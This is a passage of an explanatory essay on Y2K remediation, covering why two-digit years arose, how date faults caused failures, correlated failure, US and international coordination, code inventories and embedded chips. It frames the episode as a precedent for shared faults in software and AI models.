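# Y2K remediation as a precedent for preventing correlated failures of software and AI

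## The two-digit year and why it threatened many systems at once

The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a defect in software that stored years as two digits. Such software stored 1985 as 85, and it could treat 00 as 1900 or reject it. During the 1990s, governments and companies in many countries searched their systems for the defect, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the result. This work, known as remediation, had a fixed deadline, the rollover to 1 January 2000. Because the same defect existed in a very large number of otherwise unrelated systems, the effort is an obvious place to look for lessons about similar later problems, such as the limit that Unix clocks reach in 2038 or a fault in an AI model that many organisations rely on.

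### Why programmers left out the century

Early computer memory was expensive. Core memory for the IBM 7094, a large machine of the early 1960s, cost around $1 a byte, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. A byte holds one character, so the "19" in a single date took up about $2 worth of memory. PBS's *Y2K* gives a similar price of over $1,000 in 1950s money for a one-kilobyte memory card, and Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) gives 10 cents a bit, or 80 cents for an eight-bit byte.

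Storage outside the machine was tight as well. A punched card held 80 characters, one per column, and writing a date as 052899 instead of 05/28/1999 used six columns instead of ten. Disk storage cost about $175 a megabyte per month to lease in 1963, so dropping the century from one date in each of a million records saved about $350 a month. Invention & Technology estimates that the century digits would have made up roughly 1 per cent of all stored data, and argues that keeping them would have been wasteful.

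The high price of storage was a strong reason to use two-digit years in the 1960s, but it became a weaker one every year after that. In constant dollars, disk storage cost about 9,000 times as much in 1963 as in 1999, but only about 22 times as much by the early 1980s. Programmers kept writing two-digit years even after the price of storage no longer explained the practice.

Programmers used two-digit years partly because they did not expect their code to last. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs before he ran the US Federal Reserve, reportedly told Congress in 1998 that his colleagues had never imagined the programs would survive more than a few years. The quotation comes second-hand from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting and so had a stake in how people remember the episode. According to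 the Senate Special Committee, owners kept using old systems and added layer upon layer of updates. New software then had to exchange data with the old. Programmers could have stored four-digit years in the new software and converted them for each exchange, but the conversion added complexity and cost.

Competition among manufacturers also kept two-digit years in use. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a line of mainframes with enough capacity for four-digit years. Honeywell was selling a cheap rival that ran programs written for IBM's older 1401, and IBM, afraid of losing those customers, hurried to make the System/360 run 1401 programs too. Customers kept their old programs, which still used two-digit years.

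COBOL, the language of most business software, could hold a year of any length, so two-digit years were not technically necessary. Few programmers used the feature that allowed longer years. Taylor, in *The History and the Hype*, credits it to Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who devised it for Mormon genealogists, whose records reached back well before 1900.

Standards bodies then wrote the two-digit year into their standards. According to a timeline in Time, the White House told the National Bureau of Standards in 1967 to settle how federal computers should record dates, and the bureau, under pressure from the Pentagon, kept two digits. American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange* (1970), a proposed national standard, recorded only the last two digits of the year but allowed four where an application needed them. Even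 Bemer, who later became the best-known early critic of the practice, used YYMMDD in a draft directive for his employer, General Electric, in July 1970; his concern there was the order of year, month and day. The final standard of 1971 made four digits the default but let users shorten them. Less than twelve years before 2000, the National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988) still let federal agencies leave out the century.

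### What goes wrong when the year is 00

Suppose a program stores two-digit years and computes age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, it correctly gets 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. The effect depends on the rest of the code. If the program checks for impossible ages, it stops with an error. If the age field has no place for a minus sign (a COBOL field has none unless the programmer specifies one), the program stores 65 and treats a 35-year-old as old enough for a pension.

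The subtraction can also fail in the other direction, and it did so before 2000. Thomas retells the story of a 104-year-old woman in Winona, in the United States, who received an invitation to join an infant class in 1992 because her birth year was recorded as 88, and 92 − 88 = 4.

Interest follows the same pattern, since simple interest is the principal times the annual rate times the number of years. The Senate Special Committee notes that a faulty program could calculate the seven years from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005 as 93 years or −7, depending on its method. At 5 per cent, $1,000 earns $350 in seven years and $4,650 in 93.

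Two-digit years can also cause errors when a program compares dates without subtracting them. A program that sorts records by two-digit year puts 00 before 99, so it treats the newest records as the oldest. One automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software treated 99 as later than 00. A credit card with an expiry date in 00 looked as if it had lapsed almost a century earlier. Software that reads 00 as 1900 also gets the day of the week wrong, because 1 January 2000 was a Saturday and 1 January 1900 was a Monday. This matters for a time lock or a heating system that runs on a weekly schedule. Some programmers had also given 99 or 00 a special meaning, such as "last record in the file" or "ignore this record", so a real date in either year could trigger the wrong instruction.

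A date error that leaves a system running can do more harm than one that crashes it, because people notice a crash. At 4 a.m. on 1 January 2000, the systems that report runway visibility at British airfields compared dates with a master computer, found a disagreement and shut down. Engineers fixed them quickly. PathLAN, a pathology system in nine British hospitals, kept running. From January 2000 it miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, which are used to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome, and more than 150 women received wrong results. Some high-risk women were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. Thomas reports that the software had worked perfectly for the previous decade, so the staff had no particular reason to doubt it.

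A crash is not always better than a wrong answer. A controller that stops without warning in the middle of an industrial process can wreck the equipment around it. But a plausible wrong answer does so much harm because people act on it, and other programs store and reuse it. By the time someone notices, the owner has to fix the original fault and also find and undo everything that followed from it.

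### The second risk date

The year 2000 also posed a leap-year problem. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. Programmers who knew only the divide-by-4 rule got 2000 right by luck. Those who thought no century year was a leap year wrote software that would reject 29 February 2000 or skip to 1 March, leaving later dates a day out. Software that read 00 as 1900 could make the same error even if it applied the full rule correctly.

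Thomas says that his teams never found a PC that failed on the leap day, which suggests that the risk to PCs was small. Industrial equipment is more of a concern. He reproduces an account from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, of a failure at an aluminium plant. The plant's control software subtracted the number of days already counted from 366 and required a positive result. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was 0 and the whole system shut down, damaging equipment and delaying production. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the failure in time to override the software by hand.

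### Correlated failure

The two plants are a small example of correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, such as a defect, a supplier or a model. Most planning for breakdowns assumes that failures are independent. Suppose a factory has a controller and a backup, and each has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both on the same day is one in a million. If both machines carry the same date defect, the backup fails when the controller does and gives the factory no protection. In 1999 the International Y2K Cooperation Center noted that redundancy did not help with industrial controllers where the spare had a similar design.

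A shared cause can make many systems fail at once without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, so the expected number of failures is 10. If the systems fail independently, the count will nearly always be below 20. If a single cause makes all of them fail or none, the average is still 10, but there are no failures on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other. Repair crews and manual workarounds that are enough for ten failures will not be enough for a thousand, and neighbours who might have helped will have the same problem themselves.

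Y2K fits the definition partly because separate owners had made the same choice. A bank, a hospital and a railway that had no dealings with one another could all run programs that used the same date convention, which they got through COBOL, IBM's machines and the published standards. The defect also affected embedded systems, the processors and software built into equipment such as pumps, relays and medical devices. In Thomas's view, Y2K differed from ordinary software errors because it could make many unrelated systems fail at the same time.

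The systems also shared a trigger, the date itself, which bunched their failures together but did not confine them to one night. Programs that look ahead had to handle dates in 2000 before the year began. In the last week of December 1999, card terminals supplied by the British bank HSBC began rejecting valid cards because they checked dates four working days in advance. Cap Gemini, a consulting firm, surveyed 128 large US companies and found that 7 per cent had experienced Y2K problems by December 1997 and 37 per cent by March 1998. Gartner, a research company, expected failures to peak some time after 1 January 2000 and continue for three to five years. Owners learned from the early failures where to look for problems.

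Finally, faulty data could pass between systems. A company that had repaired its own software might still receive a file of bad dates from a supplier, which could corrupt a sound database. Of the reasons to expect many systems to fail at once, this one has the least support from later events. The feared cascade did not happen, and Thomas concludes that systems depended on one another less tightly than people had thought. He also says that the largest companies had given high priority to fixing the connections between their systems, so we can't tell how much of the outcome was due to weak dependence and how much to repairs.

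Connections between companies' systems also affected the choice of repair. Date expansion stores the year in four digits, in both the code and the data. Windowing keeps two digits and adds a rule that assigns each two-digit year to a century. Under either method, companies that exchanged dates had to agree on how to read them.

### From the first warnings to March 2000

- **1971:** Honeywell Computer Journal's *What's the Date?* (1971) urges "extreme caution" in using shortened years for machine processing. This appears to be the text behind the common claim that Bemer published the first Y2K warning that year, but it never mentions 2000.
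- **1979:** Bemer is blunter in the magazine *Interface Age*: "Don't drop the first two digits. The program may well fail from ambiguity."
- **January 1985:** Kendall (1985), in *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a post on the Usenet discussion network, warns about two-digit years in COBOL programs whose owners have lost the source code. He guesses that IBM will start work on the problem around 1995.
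- **1993:** Peter de Jager, a Canadian who had raised the problem with his manager at IBM in 1977 and got a laugh, publishes the article "Doomsday 2000".
- **1995–96:** The subject reaches the press and the US government. In 1996 Senator Robert Bennett raises it as an issue for the Senate's agenda.
- **February 1998:** President Clinton creates the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, three months after Bennett wrote to him about a lack of national leadership.
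- **2 April 1998:** The Senate votes unanimously to set up the Senate Special Committee, with authority until 29 February 2000.
- **February 1999:** The International Y2K Cooperation Center begins work with money from the World Bank.
- **1 January 2000:** The rollover. Scattered failures occur in many countries, most of them minor.
- **29 February 2000:** The leap day, and the last day of the Senate committee's mandate.
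- **1 March 2000:** Both risk dates have passed. Errors that nobody has yet noticed, PathLAN's among them, can still come to light.

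## How governments and international bodies organised the work

Programmers could repair two-digit years only if senior managers gave them the staff, time and money. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno, 1999), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that many managers at first doubted that the problem was serious or assumed that someone would invent an easy fix. More than four years passed between the computing trade press raising the issue and the president issuing an order on it.

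### From the trade press to the White House

According to Best's *The Y2K Computer Bug* (1999), Peter de Jager's "Doomsday 2000" appeared in the September 1993 issue of *Computerworld*, a magazine for computing professionals. In an extract reproduced online as *jaeger quote*, de Jager compares his profession to a driver who sees he is about to hit the car in front. His readers could understand the defect, but most did not control the budgets.

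Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York commissioned a study from Congress's research service and wrote to President Bill Clinton on 31 July 1996, a date he gave in a later Senate statement that Nuri (1998) reposted to a mailing list. In the letter, Moynihan warned that worried consumers might withdraw money from banks. He asked Clinton to appoint an aide to make sure that every federal agency, and every company doing business with the government, was ready by 1 January 1999, which would have left a year for testing. In September he introduced a bill to create a bipartisan national commission, as he told the Senate in *The Chorus Gets Larger and Louder on the Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Moynihan, 1996).

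Moynihan also suggested that the military might take command, because he had heard that the Pentagon was ahead of the other agencies. It would have been a poor choice, because the Defense Department let each service and agency manage its own repairs until 1998. That November, 48 per cent of its 2,581 mission-critical systems, those whose failure would stop its essential work, were still not ready.

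The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agency spending, also preferred to leave the work to individual agencies. In 1995 it set up an interagency committee under the Social Security Administration, which divided the job into five phases:

1. **Awareness:** win the support of senior managers.
2. **Assessment:** list the systems at risk and decide which to tackle first.
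3. **Renovation:** repair, replace or scrap them.
4. **Validation:** test the results.
5. **Implementation:** check that the systems work together, and prepare contingency plans.

Federal agencies and much of the private sector adopted this scheme, but the agencies still moved slowly. In May 1997 the OMB reported that only 21 per cent of the mission-critical systems at the 24 largest agencies were ready.

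By then members of both houses wanted someone in charge. Representatives Stephen Horn and Constance Morella, who led the two House subcommittees most involved, held a hearing on 10 July 1997. Washington Technology (1997) reported that they doubted the agencies would finish on time or within the administration's $2.8 billion estimate, and that Horn wanted Clinton to use the "bully pulpit" of the presidency. Morella said that House leaders of both parties supported a Y2K "czar" because they were unhappy with the OMB's scrutiny of agencies, according to GCN's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997).

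Senator Robert Bennett came to the same view through his work on banking. In February and April 1997, he and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee asked six financial regulators about their preparations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described extensive plans for repair and testing, but some of the others showed little more than a general awareness of the problem, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. In November Bennett wrote to Clinton and suggested a czar to oversee federal repairs and start a joint effort with the private sector. Clinton signed Executive Order 13073 on 4 February 1998. At least four members of Congress had asked for something similar over the previous 18 months, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the order.

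### The President's Council

The White House order *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by an assistant to the president. Each executive department had to send a member with enough authority to commit its resources. The order required agency heads to give Y2K "the highest priority attention" and, as far as the law allowed, to provide information, support and staff when the chair asked. The chair and the OMB director had to report jointly to the president at least once a quarter.

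The council could only ask for cooperation outside the executive branch. The order directed agencies to "assist and cooperate with" state and local governments, and to "cooperate with" the private operators of banks, telephone networks and power plants. It gave the chair no authority to make a company repair its systems.

The appointment of a czar, which Nunno describes as a shift from decentralised to more centralised management, mainly centralised oversight, since the agencies still repaired their own systems. The council aimed to "enhance, not replace" the existing arrangements (quoted in The IT Law Wiki). Some observers wanted more, including the economist Edward Yardeni, who was already using the heading "Clinton's New Council Too Weak" in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) six weeks after the order.

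The chair was John Koskinen, who had been the OMB's deputy director for management until July 1997. He told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998) that Clinton and Vice President Al Gore had asked him to come back. About twenty years later, he described the job and drew lessons from it for other crises in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. He recalls inviting the independent regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, and says they all joined, although they usually resist initiatives from the White House. He also asked every agency for a representative who could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters.

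The council then spent an afternoon listing 25 areas outside the federal government where failures would seriously harm the country, from electricity and finance to water treatment and pharmaceuticals. For each area, Koskinen tried to persuade a national trade association to organise the work with a federal agency. Many associations replied that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but had never run operations. He also had to convince them that the government would help without telling them what to do.

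The US government organised the work through working groups, each led by one or more federal agencies. The Department of Energy worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council and the American Petroleum Institute, and the Department of Transportation worked with the Air Transport Association. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, counts more than 20 groups. *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counts more than 25, in partnership with over 250 organisations.

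The groups collected information about each industry's progress, passed on solutions and planned for failures. Nobody could force companies to take part, but once an association was monitoring its members, no company wanted to be the last to finish, and industries that depended on one another began to assess each other's readiness. Many companies still held back because their lawyers feared antitrust cases and lawsuits over inaccurate statements. Congress reduced this obstacle with a disclosure law in October 1998.

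To embarrass states into acting, Koskinen and the National Governors' Association invited every state's Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting that any governor without one would quickly appoint one. He also told governors, mayors and company presidents that they did not have to understand the problem. They only had to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting, he said, because their subordinates would want to have progress to report. Some leaders asked him to attend, so he joined monthly meetings with the secretaries of defense and transportation and the mayor of Washington.

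President Clinton was slow to give his own support. In July 1998 he gave a speech on Y2K, which GCN's *President makes year 2000 stump speech* (1998) called the administration's most public statement so far, though it contained no major announcement about government systems. He raised the subject in his State of the Union address in January 1999, eighteen months after Horn and Morella had asked for such a speech. In June 1999 he amended the order to add an Information Coordination Center for the rollover, according to the White House (1999).

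### Pressure and money from Congress

Horn's subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996 and began grading federal agencies that July. By February 1999 the administration as a whole had reached a C+, its highest grade up to then. The grades carried no penalty, but the Department of Energy told the GAO that such visible measures got senior managers' attention and motivated them. The first grades relied on the agencies' own reports, so they were better at exposing slow agencies than at proving that their systems worked.

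The OMB had more direct authority over agencies. It made the largest report every quarter from May 1997, and later that year it began sorting them into three tiers. At first it put four in the bottom tier for showing too little evidence of progress, and eight in the top tier. In 1998 it required monthly reports from every agency outside the top tier, and Gore and Koskinen met the heads of those furthest behind. By March 1999 three agencies were in the bottom tier and 13 in the top.

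The Federal Aviation Administration shows how this pressure could work. In January 1998 the GAO found that the agency had no central management of its Y2K work, no complete inventory of mission-critical systems and no schedule. The agency responded by setting up a strong programme office. In early 1999 the agency was still one of the OMB's main worries, but by September the GAO judged its progress excellent. The GAO was assessing the effect of its own advice, but the OMB's reports also show the agency's late recovery.

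The Senate Special Committee, which Bennett chaired from April 1998, looked beyond the federal government. It held 35 hearings and sent hundreds of letters to public and private bodies. It could not write legislation, so Senate leaders chose members who also sat on committees that could, such as Armed Services and Judiciary. The committee says its letters to companies helped move responsibility for Y2K from technical staff to top management, a shift it regards as crucial to the outcome.

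Even so, the Senate Special Committee could not get everything it asked for. It complained that many industry groups surveyed their members and then kept the results from the public and the committee. In February 1999, after 10 hearings, it told the rest of the Senate that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, writing that "the data simply does not exist" (Senate Special Committee, 1999).

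Congress used legislation to direct federal agencies' Y2K work and to fund it. One law instructed the Internal Revenue Service to spend $376.7 million of its systems budget on Y2K repairs, and another barred the Defense Department from buying systems that were not ready for 2000. In October 1998 Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds, with $1.1 billion for defence and $2.25 billion for the rest of the government. Some conservative House Republicans had demanded that cuts elsewhere pay for it, but emergency funding did not require offsetting cuts.

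The OMB reviewed agencies' requests for this money, and Congress then had 15 days to consider each proposal. Because the fund was not divided up in advance, it could pay to fix problems that agencies discovered late. Koskinen thought the fund was a great help during the last 15 months. The Treasury Department said it could not have got some of its critical systems ready without the fund and the freedom to move its own resources around.

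### Why the government did not simply order repairs

The Senate Special Committee concluded that top-down federal regulation was not practical except in industries that were already highly regulated. Too little time remained to build a new system of rules and inspectors, and most information about readiness was out of date as soon as it was published. Finance already had regulators that could examine banks, and in March 1998 Congress extended the powers of two of them to cover contractors serving savings institutions and credit unions. The committee cited small chemical producers as an example of an industry without a comparable regulator.

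The government caused part of the shortage of time. Moynihan wrote to Clinton with 41 months left, and Clinton signed the order with 23 months left. But an earlier start might not have made general regulation workable. Some observers wanted a law requiring four-digit years in all federal electronic data exchange. Industry representatives objected that there was no time to agree on a standard and that no single standard would suit every case. They had an interest in avoiding regulation, but their second objection would have applied in 1996 too, because some owners needed repair methods that kept two-digit years.

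From August 1997, federal purchasing rules required agencies to buy systems that handled dates correctly. This put some pressure on suppliers, but it gave no one authority over the software that private companies already owned.

### Britain and the international effort

Nunno lists Britain, Canada and Australia among the few countries where Y2K may have received as much attention as in the United States. Britain had two organisations devoted to the problem, Taskforce 2000 and Action 2000. British officials had already concluded that it was too late for a complete solution and that no "silver bullet" would spare anyone the work, according to a *Financial Times* article that Moynihan (1997) described to the Senate in *On All Shores*. Large British companies also took the problem seriously. The year 2000 manager at BT, the telephone company, told Prospect for *The year 2000 bomb* that the truth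 lay somewhere between doomsday and a con.

Most other governments showed little interest at first. When a US agency held an international symposium in June 1997, only Britain, Canada, Australia and Sweden sent representatives. Later that year, another agency surveyed foreign governments about their preparations and got two replies.

Koskinen visited the United Nations in the spring of 1998. The UN passed a resolution that year calling on all countries to prepare their critical systems, but the resolution was not binding. By the summer, Koskinen had decided that the UN would not take on the problem by itself, so he and Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador, invited member countries to a meeting in New York in December. They worked with a committee of 12 Y2K leaders from around the world so that the effort would not look like an American project.

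Koskinen had hoped that about 30 countries would attend the first meeting. About 120 sent delegates, although he later told Congress that probably half of them "weren't sure why they were there". More than 170 came to the second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun a serious national effort, according to the Senate Special Committee. The meetings probably helped, but the deadline was also six months closer, which would have pushed countries to act anyway.

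The delegates at the first meeting wanted a permanent point of contact, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened two months later. It worked under UN auspices and with World Bank money, but was never an official part of either institution. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) considered this an advantage, because its connection with the UN and the Bank gave it access to governments, while its lack of formal status spared it the delays of a larger bureaucracy.

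The centre mainly connected the national coordinators, the officials in charge of Y2K in each country, and passed on what they learned. It sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days and listed 45 regional conferences among its efforts. It also helped prepare a network of donor governments and international agencies that could assist a country if failures were more than it could handle. The centre could not make a country repair its systems, and most of the money for repairs came from elsewhere. Developed countries gave poorer ones over $100 million in direct project aid, and the World Bank lent another $169 million for Y2K work.

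The centre says that countries which started late saved time by not repeating tests that others had already done. The Senate Special Committee agrees that shared information "probably" helped them catch up. But repair tools also became much faster and cheaper during the same period, and neither body separates the effect of better tools from that of shared information.

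## Finding date-dependent code and chips

An organisation had to know which systems it had before it could repair them. Witnesses told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that many firms and public agencies discovered during their Y2K work that their inventories of computer systems were wrong or missing. The Defense Department, which owned nearly half of the federal government's computers, did not know at first how many mission-critical systems it had.

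### The five phases

In February 1997, the GAO gave Congress a draft guide (GAO, 1997) that drew heavily on the interagency committee's work. The final version, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (GAO, 1997), appeared in September and kept the committee's five phases, from awareness to implementation. The GAO later reported that federal agencies and other organisations had used its guides widely. Most of the GAO's advice was about management because it considered Y2K a technically simple but very large problem.

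In the awareness phase, the GAO wanted senior managers to issue a written policy, appoint a programme manager and choose contacts in every part of the agency. It doubted that most agencies had the skills for the rest of the job, because few of their software groups were above the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model, a scale for rating how well an organisation manages software work. In the renovation phase, which followed assessment, programmers had to tell everyone who exchanged data with the agency about any change in date format.

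The GAO expected validation to take more than a year and more than half of the budget, because agencies had to test their systems together as well as one at a time. It published a separate guide to testing in 1998. In the implementation phase, agencies would return the repaired systems to use, sometimes with the old versions running alongside. The GAO estimated that formal testing finds only 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, so it wanted the final tests finished by autumn 1999 to leave time to fix the remaining errors.

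Nobody could move the deadline, so planners worked backwards from it. Repairs had to end by mid-1998 to leave enough time for testing, and the OMB told agencies to finish assessing their mission-critical systems by June 1997. At the end of August, only 12 of the 24 largest agencies had finished. The other 12 accounted for about 70 per cent of the government's expected Y2K costs.

An error in assessment affected every later phase. If an agency left a system out of its inventory, nobody repaired or tested it. The agency also left it out when calculating the percentage of its systems that were ready, so the figure overstated its progress.

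### How to build an inventory

The GAO advised agencies to start with the work they did rather than their machines. An agency that paid pensions, for example, would list the steps in paying one, then the systems each step relied on, then the owner of each system. The list also had to cover equipment outside the computer department's control, such as telephone exchanges and building systems.

Next, the agency looked for each system's source code, the text that programmers write and edit. Computers usually run a translated version, which is very hard for people to read or change. A program can therefore keep working for years after its owner has lost the source code, as Kendall had warned in 1985. The GAO told agencies to mark such programs as non-repairable, which meant agencies had to replace or retire them.

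When the source code was available, programmers searched it for date fields. A program might store a date in a field called DUE-DATE and later copy it to one called WORK-1. A search for the word "date" would find only the first field, so a person or a more capable tool had to follow the date through the program. No tool could do this for every system. The Senate Special Committee cited an estimate of 36 million programs worldwide and counted more than 500 programming languages in use.

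The agency also had to trace the files it exchanged with other organisations. It needed to contact each partner, agree on a date format, and plan for files that failed to arrive or contained bad dates. If a partner kept two-digit years, the agency could write a bridge, a program that converts dates as they pass from one system to another. The Senate Special Committee found that it was often unclear whether federal, state or local officials were responsible for these connections.

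Finally, the agency ranked its systems by how much harm a failure would do and when the first failure was likely. A program that forecast five years ahead had to handle the year 2000 by 1995, so it might need repair before a more important program that handled only the current day's transactions. The GAO advised agencies to separate the systems they had to fix from those they should fix and those that could wait. Connections between systems made this harder, because a minor system might supply data that a vital one needed.

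### Social Security's second look

The Social Security Administration, whose programmes served more than 50 million people, first encountered the problem in 1989, when one of its benefit systems had trouble projecting dates past 1999. Its systems office warned the rest of the agency and drew up a plan. By the time GAO's *Social Security Administration* (1997) reviewed the work, other agencies regarded the agency as a leader.

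The agency started with the central mainframes that held its main databases. These mainframes ran about 34 million lines of code in 24,000 modules, each performing a particular business function. The agency bought software to help find the date fields. By autumn 1997, the agency reported that it had repaired almost 80 per cent of the modules and checked that they still performed their original functions.

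The agency had also written to the organisations that exchanged data with it, beginning in 1995. Its database listed more than 6,700 files exchanged with outside bodies, including hundreds of government agencies and thousands of businesses. It gave priority to about 100 incoming files that affected its ability to pay benefits. It planned to check all incoming data against records it knew to be valid, because a file could have the right date format but the wrong dates.

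But the agency had left the state disability offices out of its first assessment. When someone applied for disability benefits, a Social Security field office checked the non-medical requirements and sent the application to one of 54 offices run by the states and territories. That office decided whether the applicant was medically eligible and reported back. The offices made more than two million initial decisions in fiscal year 1996, using state-owned computers.

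Social Security began to assess these state offices only in December 1996, seven years after it had discovered the problem. The two contractors that had installed the software in 42 of them reported about 33 million lines of code to check. Officials had believed that the central systems contained about 95 per cent of the agency's mission-critical software. If all of the state code counts as mission-critical, the central systems contained only about half, or 34 million of 67 million lines.

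That comparison probably exaggerates the extra work, because many offices had started with the same software. But each state had modified its copy, so the contractors had to assess 42 different systems. The other 12 offices either processed claims by hand or used their own software, and officials at one of them expected to review 600,000 lines of code in more than 400 programs.

The agency had given priority to the systems its own systems office developed and ran. If it had followed a disability claim from start to finish, it would have reached the state offices immediately. According to Government Executive (1997), the agency did not dispute the auditors' findings but insisted that the situation was under control. It had no specific contingency plans at the time because officials believed they had started early enough to repair everything before anything failed.

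Estimates of the size of the job depended on what people included. Koskinen later wrote in Government Executive that Social Security had over 50 million lines of code to check, well above the auditors' figure for the mainframes and well below the total that included the state offices.

In 1999 the agency used another tool to search applications that it had already certified as ready. By July it had searched about 92 per cent of the 284 applications that the tool could handle and had found more than 1,500 date errors, or about six per application. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2000) describes the tool as a way to find defects that programmers had introduced after certification. The errors therefore show that a certificate could go out of date whenever someone changed the software, and they aren't evidence that the first search was careless.

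The agency corrected these errors and recertified the applications by December. Over the rollover weekend it found three faults. Some emails carried the date 1900, others had the wrong century in the subject line, and some reports left a zero out of the year. The agency reported that none affected its service to the public.

### Why embedded systems alarmed engineers

Owners of embedded systems had much less information to work from than owners of office software, who could usually read their programs. Thomas cites a British government estimate of about 7 billion embedded systems worldwide in 1996. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, a weaker source, gives 35 billion embedded chips for the United States alone. The two estimates measure different things, since one system can contain many chips, and a factory could not use either to work out how many systems or chips it owned.

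A circuit board could hold 20 to 50 chips from various manufacturers. Two devices with the same name, model number and year could contain different chips, so a successful test of one did not prove the other was safe. The software was often stored in permanent memory, and the owner had no source code to search.

According to *Embedded Systems and Y2K*, some clock chips counted only the last two digits of the year. When the count passed from 99 to 00, the software that read the clock put 19 in front and got 1900. Other chips might store all four digits but have the first two permanently set to 19. Such a chip would correctly show 1999 and then go back to 1900, so an inspector who saw a four-digit year could not assume that the device was safe.

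A chip could contain a clock that its equipment never used, because manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing where they would end up. Engineers could check with a clock-forward test, setting the device to a future date and watching what it did. But first they had to find the device and take it out of service, and some of the equipment was in places few people had thought to look. Anderson's *Occupational Safety and Health Implications of the Millennium Bug* warned workplace safety staff that their exposure monitors and laboratory instruments might have the bug.

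The failure of a minor device could have serious effects. Lifts, for example, track dates for maintenance and alarms. When Thomas was helping Heathrow Airport with its Y2K work, managers told him they would have to close the airport if the lifts failed. Electricity companies used embedded chips throughout their power stations and networks, and worried about them more than their office computers.

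### From 2–3 per cent to 0.001 per cent

Early tests seemed to justify the alarm, but later tests led to a much lower forecast. The British report that Thomas cites put the failure rate in 1997 at around 5 per cent for embedded systems, around 15 per cent in manufacturing, and 50 to 80 per cent for more sophisticated systems. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3 per cent of embedded chips would fail, or at least 20,000 in a million. In its final report, the Senate Special Committee used tests from the last quarter of 1999 to forecast a failure rate of 0.001 per cent, or 10 in a million.

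The committee did not explain why the forecast had changed so much. One likely reason is that few devices use the year in calculations. A controller that runs a pump for ten minutes every hour has to measure time, but it does not need the year. Shortly before the rollover, the International Y2K Cooperation Center also noted that most infrastructure made only limited use of digital controls, according to E-Commerce Times.

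A chip with a date fault also does not necessarily stop the equipment around it. A tissue processor in a US veterans' hospital would not accept 2000 as a date in automatic mode, but staff could still operate it by hand. In a Malaysian hospital, a machine that monitors babies' heartbeats printed the wrong date and kept working. Both machines would fail a test for correct dates, but a manager who wanted to know whether patients could still be treated would be much less worried.

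The early figures may also reflect a confusion between chips and the functions they served. Suppose 2 per cent of chips are faulty and the faults are independent. A board with 20 chips has a 33 per cent chance of containing at least one faulty chip. With 3 per cent faulty and 50 chips on the board, the chance rises to 78 per cent. Anyone who treated every faulty chip as a broken machine would expect a disaster, even if most of the faulty chips did nothing important. If 0.001 per cent of chips were faulty, about one 50-chip board in 2,000 would contain a faulty chip.

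Some of the difference may come from which devices were tested and when. Early testers may have chosen equipment they already suspected, and by late 1999 owners had replaced or repaired some of the devices that had failed. The 0.001 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of what would have happened if nobody had looked.

### What the search found

By February 1999, engineers had found faults that needed fixing in medical treatment devices, water and electricity control systems, runway lighting and building security systems. The Senate Special Committee's list of problems after the rollover includes many in embedded systems, although the committee could not verify every case or prove that Y2K was the cause. Hospitals in Egypt and Sweden reported problems with dialysis machines. Breath-testing instruments failed in Hong Kong, and a security system at a federal building in Omaha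 froze with the doors open.

Many of the medical faults on the list were only wrong date stamps, but a bone-density scanner at Tokushima University in Japan miscalculated patients' ages. Engineers most needed to find devices like this one, because its date error changed a medical result.

Engineers learned that the failure rate was low only by testing, so the low rate does not show that the search was a waste. But they could have found out much earlier that the first forecasts were too high. If they had tested 300 randomly chosen chips in 1997 and found no faults, they could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of chips were faulty.

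A random sample would have required a list of chips to choose from, which few organisations had. It also would have given only an average failure rate, so a hospital would still have had to check its own dialysis machines or rely on the manufacturer to know whether they were safe. The owner of a fax machine that might print the wrong date could have waited until January to see whether it did.

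## Repairing the code, and the date windows that expired in 2020

In the mid-1990s, the people planning Y2K repairs expected a shortage of programmers who could fix the faulty programs once organisations had found them.

### The shortage that did not stop the work

Much of the old code was in COBOL. Dan Lohrmann, who was chief information officer of a Michigan state department from 1997 to 2000, told IT Brew that upgrading COBOL was probably 90 per cent of the problem. He had a team of 200 to review the state's networks, software and retirement system. Roger Grimes, who ran a Y2K consulting business, told IT Brew that the job would have been easy if the problem had been limited to COBOL, but other languages had it too.

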